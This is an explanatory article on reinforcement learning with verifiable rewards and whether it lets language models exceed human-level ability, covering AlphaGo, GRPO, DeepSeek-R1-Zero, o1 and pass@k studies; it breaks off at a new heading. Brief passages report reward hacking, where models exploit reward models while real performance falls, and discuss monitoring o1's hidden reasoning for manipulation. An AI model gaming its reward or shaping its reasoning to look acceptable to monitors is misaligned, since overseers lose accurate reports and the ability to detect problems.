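# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as the answer to the imitation ceiling, 2024–2026

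## The claim that imitating human text caps ability at the human level

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position in the text, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This is called next-token prediction, and the resulting network is a *base model*. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

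Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as well-written answers to questions. Reinforcement learning replaces the example to copy with a score, called a reward. The model makes attempts, and training makes those with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps before the answer.

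The *imitation ceiling* is the idea that a model trained to predict human text cannot become better than the humans who wrote it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that because the model's only objective is to match what people produced, one might expect it to equal an expert at best. Since 2024 the main answer has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model based on an automatic check of its result, such as a comparison with a known answer.

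The dispute affects arguments about the risk from superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. These arguments often assume that language models are the likely way to reach it. If the ceiling holds, language models will stop at the human level. People could still do harm with human-level systems, which run fast and in many copies, but the argument that a machine could outthink its overseers would apply only to some other kind of machine.

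### Three strengths of the objection

People who raise the objection can mean quite different things by it, and evidence that destroys one reading may leave another untouched.

The boldest reading of the claim, the *output version*, holds that no output of the model can be better than the best human's. A single proof or game that no person could produce would refute it.

On the *skill version* of the claim, a model can tidy up and recombine what people wrote, but it can't gain a skill that is absent from the text. A model could know both law and cryptography, and so have broader knowledge than a specialist in either, but everything it knew would already have been written down by someone.

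The *signal version* concerns the training and makes no direct claim about results. Imitation rewards a match with what people wrote, so nothing in it pushes the model past them. The model might exceed people here and there as a side effect, but more imitation would not reliably take it further. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, hold something close to this. They argue that imitation "in isolation" has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important tasks and probably cannot, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. (Silver has a commercial interest in the point: his company, according to its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, works with no imitation at all.)

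Silver and Sutton support the claim with a thought experiment. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago may explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago may explain it in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments, but a system that only reproduces the text of its age has no such way to correct itself. The example is persuasive for physics, but its implications for mathematics are less clear, because much mathematical progress comes from working out the consequences of what is already written down.

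### What prediction can do without reinforcement learning

Two replies to the objection don't depend on reinforcement learning. One comes from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is vastly harder for large numbers. Scientific papers are a less extreme example, because the researchers ran the experiment and recorded the result, while a model has to predict the result from the methods section. The training score therefore keeps improving well after the model becomes as able as the people who wrote its training text.

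Yudkowsky's argument is correct about what the training rewards, and it rules out one version of the ceiling, the idea that prediction becomes pointless at the human level. But we can infer little from it about how capable a real network will become. Yudkowsky himself grants that GPT models will not factorise products of large primes, and readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also argued that the best conceivable score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system achieves.

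A model can also have an ability without showing it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. The comparison is fair, but the model's output still contains the errors. A base model is rewarded for continuing a mediocre proof in a mediocre way, since a brilliant next line that no human author would have written earns a poor prediction score. So the signal version of the claim survives in a narrower form. Prediction pushes a model towards superhuman skill at *guessing what people wrote*, but not towards writing something better.

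Experiments support the other reply. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written records of chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 in their best settings. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players.

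The mathematics behind this is short, and it begins by vindicating the objection. Suppose that *k* experts supply the data and that expert *i* picks moves with the probabilities f_i. A perfect imitator learns the average of these, f̄ = (f_1 + … + f_k)/k. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

R(f̄) = (R(f_1) + … + R(f_k))/k ≤ max R(f_i).

If a model samples exactly as a fixed group of experts would and meets the same positions, its expected performance is an average of theirs, so it provably cannot beat the best of them.

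A model trained to imitate people can outperform them if it favours its most probable option instead of sampling faithfully. A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it does this. At 1 it draws from the learned probabilities, and near 0 it always takes the most probable option. If ten players each find the best move in some position six times in ten and scatter their mistakes over many different bad moves, a faithful imitator also finds the best move six times in ten. Near temperature 0, it plays the most common choice, which is the best move, every time, in effect taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues saw the improvement only at low temperature, as this account predicts. They also found the gain in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

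Voting helps only where the voters make different mistakes. That probably explains the result for the network capped at 1500, whose training games had less variety in the moves played. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a noisy 2000 player. For the same reason, averaging is unlikely to take a model past the frontier of a science, where experts lack the same knowledge and no majority can vote for a proof that nobody has. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find novel solutions beyond a human expert.

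Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two ways besides averaging that a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They test all three on short paragraphs that simulated experts write about fictional people and places. With averaging alone, a model trained on 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, and who erred independently, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also learn to follow the right expert for each question, provided that experts write more often about what they know than about what they don't. Finally, it can combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows a person's employer and another knows where that employer has its office, a model that has learned both facts can say where the person works, which neither expert could.

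The combined answer somewhat weakens the skill version, because nobody already knew it. But all its ingredients were in the text, so a defender can narrow the claim to ingredients. The output version is harder to defend if "the best human" means the best human in the training data, since the chess networks clearly beat the best in theirs. A rating of 1500 doesn't disprove it if the phrase means the best human alive. At that level, the networks were still slightly weaker than the lowest setting of the chess program Stockfish that the researchers used as an opponent.

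### The precedent in Go and chess

In the board game Go, a computer program had already gone from imitating people to beating the best of them. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo to imitate human players and to win in separate stages. One network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. A second network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself, receiving a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

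The two training rules differ by one factor. With s for the position, a for the move, p for the probability that the network gives to the move, and θ for the network's parameters, the updates are

copying: Δθ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂θ

winning: Δθ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂θ × z

In the copying stage, a is the move the human played, and the update always makes it more probable. In the winning stage, a is the network's own move and z is the result of the game, so the update makes each of the network's moves more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. This second update rule does not depend on human moves. The retrained network beat the copying network in more than 80% of their games.

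During play, AlphaGo also ran a tree search, which explores likely continuations and estimates how they turn out. The copying network was still useful as a source of candidate moves for this search, where it worked better than the stronger network. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

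The next system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that started from random play with only the rules. In every position, a tree search guided by the network chose moves that were usually better than the network's own first choices. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. Strictly speaking, this is still imitation, but the network imitates its own search, which improves as the network does. Imitation therefore sets a ceiling only when its source is fixed. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

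The same paper contains a control experiment that bears directly on the signal version of the claim. The team trained a network of identical design on human moves. This network predicted the moves of human professionals more accurately than the self-taught network did, but it played worse, and the self-taught program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. Past a certain point, then, getting better at predicting human moves did not mean getting better at Go. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known.

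AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of strategy, but much of its strength came from search during play. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the fully trained system scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Starting with human knowledge was no great handicap. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but added human games and hand-made features, reached 4,858. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Language models all begin from human text, so Master is arguably the closer precedent for them.

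*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Starting from random play, its program, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that it was surprising that one design could be both general and strong, since earlier programs had needed handcrafted methods for each game.

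Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero's independence from human knowledge removed a primary limit on how smart machines can become. That was fair for Go, but board games have properties that most work in language lacks. A small program can simulate the game perfectly and score the final position without error, millions of times over with little computation. Every finished game has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce something to learn from. In self-play, the opponent is also always about as strong as the player, which keeps the difficulty right.

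Unlike a game, a legal opinion or a research plan has no program that can simulate the client or the laboratory, and no rule that settles who has won. Silver and Sutton distinguish closed problems, which have a single, precise reward, from open-ended problems, which have many ill-defined ones. They write that the game-playing methods did not carry over to open-ended problems, and that the field turned to imitating human data because it covered so many more tasks. Even when answers can be checked, it is hard to start learning from random behavior. A player making random moves still wins half its games against another random player, but random tokens will practically never form a correct proof, so a model that starts this way gets almost no reward to learn from.

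### The answer in four premises

RLVR tries to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The base model, trained on human text, is good enough for some of its attempts to succeed, and an automatic check then determines which ones did, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Lambert, one of the researchers who coined the term RLVR, notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such training seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that the base model has to be fairly capable already. The first successful models of this kind were OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

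As an answer to the imitation ceiling, the case for RLVR needs four premises.

1. The reward does not come from human examples.
2. Training on that reward yields solutions beyond what the starting model offers.
3. The results surpass the best humans.
4. The method reaches the fields that matter.

Premise 1 is the reply to the signal version. In RLVR, as Lambert describes it, a correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever route the model took, so the model is not penalized for an argument that no human would have written. The older practice was to reward answers that people prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings bring the ceiling back, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Verifiable rewards still depend partly on people, who choose the problems and often write the answer key, which can hold only answers that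 somebody already had. But tests for a program, or a checker for formal proofs, can approve a solution that nobody knew.

Premise 2 is the response to the skill version of the claim, and it is where the analogy with Go is weakest. An update can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. If the base model never produces a correct solution to a problem, there is no success to reinforce, and training may amount to *sharpening*, which makes solutions the base model could already produce more frequent but adds no new ones. Lambert himself describes RLVR as a way to turn behaviours that rarely work in the base model into robust ones. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can build knowledge from nothing when every game yields a winner, but it leaves open what happens when most attempts earn zero reward.

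Premise 3 concerns the output version in its demanding sense, where the standard is the best living humans at a named task. Contests allow a direct comparison with those people, but contest problems have known solutions. Open problems are the harder test because there is no human solution to imitate.

Premise 4 connects the argument to superintelligence. AlphaZero satisfies the other three premises for three board games, and nobody considers it a superintelligence. A language model that surpassed everyone at checkable mathematics and programming would matter far more, but it would still be unclear whether it could do the same in medicine, law, politics and most of science. Silver and Sutton are optimistic because they say the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, exam results and health data, and a system could learn from these as AlphaGo learned from wins.

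Each such signal is a proxy, and a model may raise it without achieving the goal it stands for. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' satisfaction could guide the choice of signals and correct it over time, which would make the reward depend partly on people again. They consider this harmless as long as people report on consequences, such as whether a cake they ate was good, and do not judge the recipe in advance. That distinction works well for a cake, but when advice takes twenty years to show its consequences, somebody will have to judge it before they are known.

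## How reinforcement learning on checked answers works

Developers have published enough of the RLVR training procedure to check the first premise, that the reward does not come from human examples. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open language models. Lambert recalls that they first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But a ground truth is a single known answer, and a programming task has many correct solutions that a test can verify.

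In 2022 and 2023, before the idea had its name, methods such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner") had models write out their reasoning and learn from the attempts that reached the right answer. According to Lambert, these early methods either did not scale as far as later ones or improved mathematics and programming but weakened the model's other abilities.

### What the training maximizes

Let x be a problem from a training set D, and let y be everything the model writes in response, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer. The model, with parameters θ, gives this text the probability π_θ(y|x). A check returns the score v(x, y), usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training searches for the parameters that maximize

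J(θ) = E[v(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over problems from D and over attempts that the model writes. When each score is 1 or 0, the first term is the share of attempts that succeed.

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's attempts. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours text that is improbable under the reference model. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalised. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, their models moved further from the starting point, and the average score across a broad set of tests usually fell.

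Human text can re-enter through this penalty, because the reference model learned from it. If the reference stays fixed, the best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(v(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.1, the probability of each correct attempt rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to each wrong one. All correct attempts gain the same factor, so their probabilities keep the ratios they had in the reference model. If a correct conventional proof was ten times as probable as a correct but strange one, it stays ten times as probable. The penalty therefore still allows training to favor right answers, but it preserves human habits in how the model reaches them.

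In practice, the penalty holds the model only loosely to the reference model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which documents DeepSeek's first two reasoning models, Guo, Yang and colleagues report a β of only 0.001. They also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall. Others drop the penalty altogether. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a popular variant, DAPO, that does so, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives encouraging exploration as the reason.

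### How this differs from learning human preferences

Training on human preferences uses almost the same formula, but the output of a second network, the reward model, replaces v(x, y). Developers collect pairs of responses with a judgement about which is better, and train the reward model to predict such judgements. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as keeping the objective and replacing the reward model with a verification function.

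Lambert's textbook illustrates the difference with two prompts. One is a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Scoring the explanation means judging its clarity and completeness, and no answer is definitively correct. The other is a request for the sum of the primes below 20. A few lines of code can ignore the working, find the final number in the response, and compare it with 77.

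A reward model is also easier to exploit than a check, although checks can be faulty too. A reward model is a network, and reinforcement learning tends to find its errors. When Guo and colleagues trained against their model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model obtains the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert and colleagues found that, on school arithmetic problems, the check alone worked better than the check combined with a reward model's scores.

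### GRPO, one step at a time

The objective defines what to maximize but not how to change billions of parameters to do it. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO repeats five steps.

1. Take a problem and let the current model write a group of G separate answers. DeepSeek used 16.
2. Run the check on each answer to get the rewards r_1, …, r_G.
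3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. This gives each answer its *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean)/std.
5. Change the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, since GRPO only compares the answers with one another.

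The final step is close to the rule that trained AlphaGo to win:

Δθ ∝ Σ A_i × ∂ log π_θ(y_i|x)/∂θ.

The advantage A_i replaces the game result z. Each answer corresponds to a whole game, and each token to a move.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If a share p of the answers is correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight answers, a single correct one gets +2.65, while if seven are correct, each gets +0.38. A rare correct answer to a hard problem therefore changes the model much more than a correct answer to an easy one.

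Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the step that solved the problem. Only over many attempts are useful steps reinforced more than useless ones, because they occur more often in correct solutions. This crude credit assignment partly explains why the method needs so many samples.

The complete algorithm adds a safeguard against overly large updates. DeepSeek's system generates 8,192 answers at a time and makes 16 updates from them, so by the later updates the model has changed slightly since it generated the answers. GRPO therefore compares each answer's new probability with its old one and ignores further gains once the ratio leaves a set range.

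Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, estimates advantages with an additional network called the value model. The value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer and is usually about as large as the model being trained. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model being trained may later retract what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation but does not seem to add ability. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning.

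Suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the average reward and each answer's difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Any drift penalty still applies, but it carries no information about the problem. The same happens when all eight answers are correct, so the training in *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

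The signal fades quickly as problems get harder. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, this falls to 1.6%. (Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.) For a problem far beyond the model, training may use its entire budget without producing a reward of 1.

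In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting search as largely blind, because the model finds out only whether it succeeded and gets no hint about what to try instead. To address this, they train a copy of the model to split hard questions into easier sub-questions. The model succeeds more often with these as hints, and it is then trained to produce the successful solutions without them. The copy also learns by reinforcement and is rewarded when its sub-questions help a solver reach the right answer, so the hints do not come from people or a stronger model.

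### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training without worked solutions

Tülu 3 used RLVR as the last training stage, after the model had already learned from example answers and from preferences. In the largest Tülu 3 model, this stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%, though about half of that gain only recovered what the preference stage had lost. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues instead skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

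They did this because they expected human examples of reasoning to impose the imitation ceiling. Written solutions also tend to leave out the moments when the writer checks a step or goes back, so a model that copies these solutions has little chance to learn either habit.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with the known one or ran the submitted program against test cases. A format reward made the model put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, but not how. Guo and colleagues used no reward model because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs.

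Training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

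The base model may have seen the AIME problems in training, because its training text ran to July 2024, months after the contest. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with test questions or their solutions, but Guo and colleagues concede that this cannot catch paraphrases. But memorized answers are unlikely to explain most of the result. On China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, which took place after the text was collected, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model from the same base scored 43.2%.

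The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length itself earned no reward. Longer attempts were probably correct more often, so the updates made long answers more likely. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

The content of the reasoning also changed. Words associated with checking and doubt, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly occurred early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one passage, which Guo and colleagues present as an "aha moment", the model interrupts a calculation to start again.

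R1-Zero did not invent these habits. Its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge contained many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. By their account, the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning identified and improved the good ones. R1-Zero was not given human solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, but those in the earlier training data had shaped what it was likely to try.

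This stage was cheap compared with its effect. DeepSeek reports that the stage took 101,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of training the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1 and smaller models

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in four stages, which reintroduced human examples and preferences.

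The team collected several thousand correct chains of thought from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team trained the base model to imitate this set, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on checked answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.

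In the third stage, the researchers used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. They fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of these solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Finally, they ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. They used checked answers throughout, but added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them encouraged reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that preference rewards became feasible then only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

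The scores below come from Guo and colleagues. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers higher than a comparison model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| After imitating the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
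| After reinforcement learning on checked answers | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| R1, after the final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

The rewritten examples made the answers more agreeable, but the model that had only imitated them reasoned worse than R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss on the AIME. These results and the final model's lower score on GPQA Diamond suggest that human style may hold a model back, but the comparison isn't controlled. Guo and colleagues attribute the imitation-only model's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples, and R1's first round of reinforcement learning also had a tighter length limit than the later part of R1-Zero's. A separate experiment on a small model gives better evidence, though of a weaker effect. Rewarding the model for keeping to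 one language slightly lowered its programming scores and left its mathematics scores about the same.

The 78.1% model learned entirely by imitation, but its reasoning examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and a check had filtered out the wrong answers. AlphaGo Zero's network also imitated a source better than itself, its own search.

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples for *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It fine-tuned six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The resulting models reasoned better than the standard versions, without any reinforcement learning of their own. Distillation moves the ceiling to the larger model's level, as Chen and colleagues point out, and it is difficult for the smaller model to exceed that level by imitation alone.

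### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

R1 is the best documented early case, but OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had announced o1 four months earlier, on 12 September. OpenAI attributed o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It said that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one was not working.

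The most influential part was a pair of plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One showed accuracy rising with the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with *test-time compute*, the computation the model uses to work on a problem after training. Both plots had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a steady rise means that each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much computation as the one before.

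A developer pays for training once, and it improves every later answer. Test-time compute adds to the cost of each answer, but a user can reserve it for problems that justify the expense. Before o1, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. OpenAI said the limits on scaling o1's approach were substantially different.

OpenAI withheld most of the details needed to repeat the work. It did not describe the algorithm or the training problems, or say how much computation it used. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the full version for the sake of user experience and competitive advantage, and because it wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring would be less informative if the company also trained that reasoning to look acceptable.

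OpenAI did not specify in its o1 announcement what earned a reward. Lambert counts o1 among the first successes of RLVR, a reasonable inference from its strengths in mathematics and programming, but the announcement does not confirm this or rule out a learned reward model. ARC Prize, an organization that runs a reasoning benchmark, concluded at the time that o1 still relied on a fixed body of pre-training data, to which OpenAI could add many model-written chains of thought. R1-Zero is therefore a much better test of premise 1 than o1.

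### What people still supply

In the R1-Zero recipe, people still provided the base model's training text, the reference answers and most of the problems, and they chose how to check the answers. Not all of these contributions could limit the reward to human-level performance.

The base model determines which attempts occur. This is a serious limit, as the group of eight wrong answers shows, but it belongs to premise 2 because it restricts which attempts are available to reward.

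The problems and answers come closer to undermining premise 1. DeepSeek's sets for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 17,000 programming-contest tasks. Each mathematics question had a known reference answer, so this part of the training could not reward solving an open problem. But a known answer does not determine the model's method, or how reliably and quickly the model can find the answer. A student can similarly surpass a textbook's author by practising on exercises that the author has already solved.

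A fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful for training. When a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 answers are entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from them. Once it solves the entire set every time, training stops, and developers must find harder problems with answers they can trust. Part of DeepSeek's set of 15,000 logic questions consisted of artificially generated puzzles with automatic checks, which suggests that developers need not depend on human authors when a program can produce both a problem and its check.

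The check determines what counts as success. DeepSeek's training had a large gap because Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs, whose correctness was too difficult to determine. The mathematics training therefore used only problems whose answer is a number or a formula. For several thousand programming problems without public test cases, an older DeepSeek model wrote the tests, and the team filtered them using solutions already known to be right or wrong. Human work thus helped select the tests, but a new program that passed them would have received full reward even if it resembled none of those solutions.

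Premise 1 holds for R1-Zero in the sense relevant to the objection, because the reward depended on whether an answer was correct and not on whether it resembled human work. It holds only partly for R1, which also learned from edited examples and preference models. OpenAI published too little about o1 to determine whether the premise holds for that model. When answers are checked against a human answer key, the premise applies to how the model reaches an answer but not to the answer itself, which must match the key.

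## Whether the training creates ability or sharpens what was there

Premise 2 is that training on checked answers yields solutions the starting model could not produce. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME doesn't settle this, because a single-attempt score can rise in two ways. The model may learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may already solve them once in fifty tries and learn to do so nearly every time. To tell these apart, researchers give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and see whether it ever succeeds.

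### Giving the base model more attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n attempts (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

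where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.01. After training, the model solves the easier problem with probability 0.95 and never solves the harder one. With one attempt per problem, the expected share of problems solved is 0.475 for the trained model and 0.255 for the base model. With five attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, at 0.509 to 0.500, and with 256 it leads by about 0.96 to 0.50. The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check thousands of candidates and needs only one success.

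A run of failures can't prove that a model's success rate is zero. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

### The finding that base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), and most of the later dispute is about their results. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models that other groups had trained with RLVR. They used six benchmarks, from school word problems to the 2024 AIME, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the benchmark. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples.

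The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with especially strong AIME results, also eventually lost their lead, though one had started nearly 30% ahead. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

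The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. They support this with *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. This evidence is weaker than the solve counts, both because it rests on two problems and because an average over tokens can easily hide the few steps that matter. If the base model gives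 every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten decisive tokens instead have a probability of only 0.001 each, the perplexity rises to just 1.19, although the base model would almost never make those ten choices together.

Lucky guesses could inflate the solve counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may get some of them right through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, against 23 of 25 for the trained model. For the AIME, they first removed problems the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for five of six problems (they set aside a seventh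 as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. These checks make it implausible that guessing explains the whole pattern, but a dozen AIME cases are too few to show how much of it guessing explains.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k tested. So the base model was not at the limit of what a network of its size can do. It could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher but did not find them through its own checked attempts.

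### How longer training changes the picture

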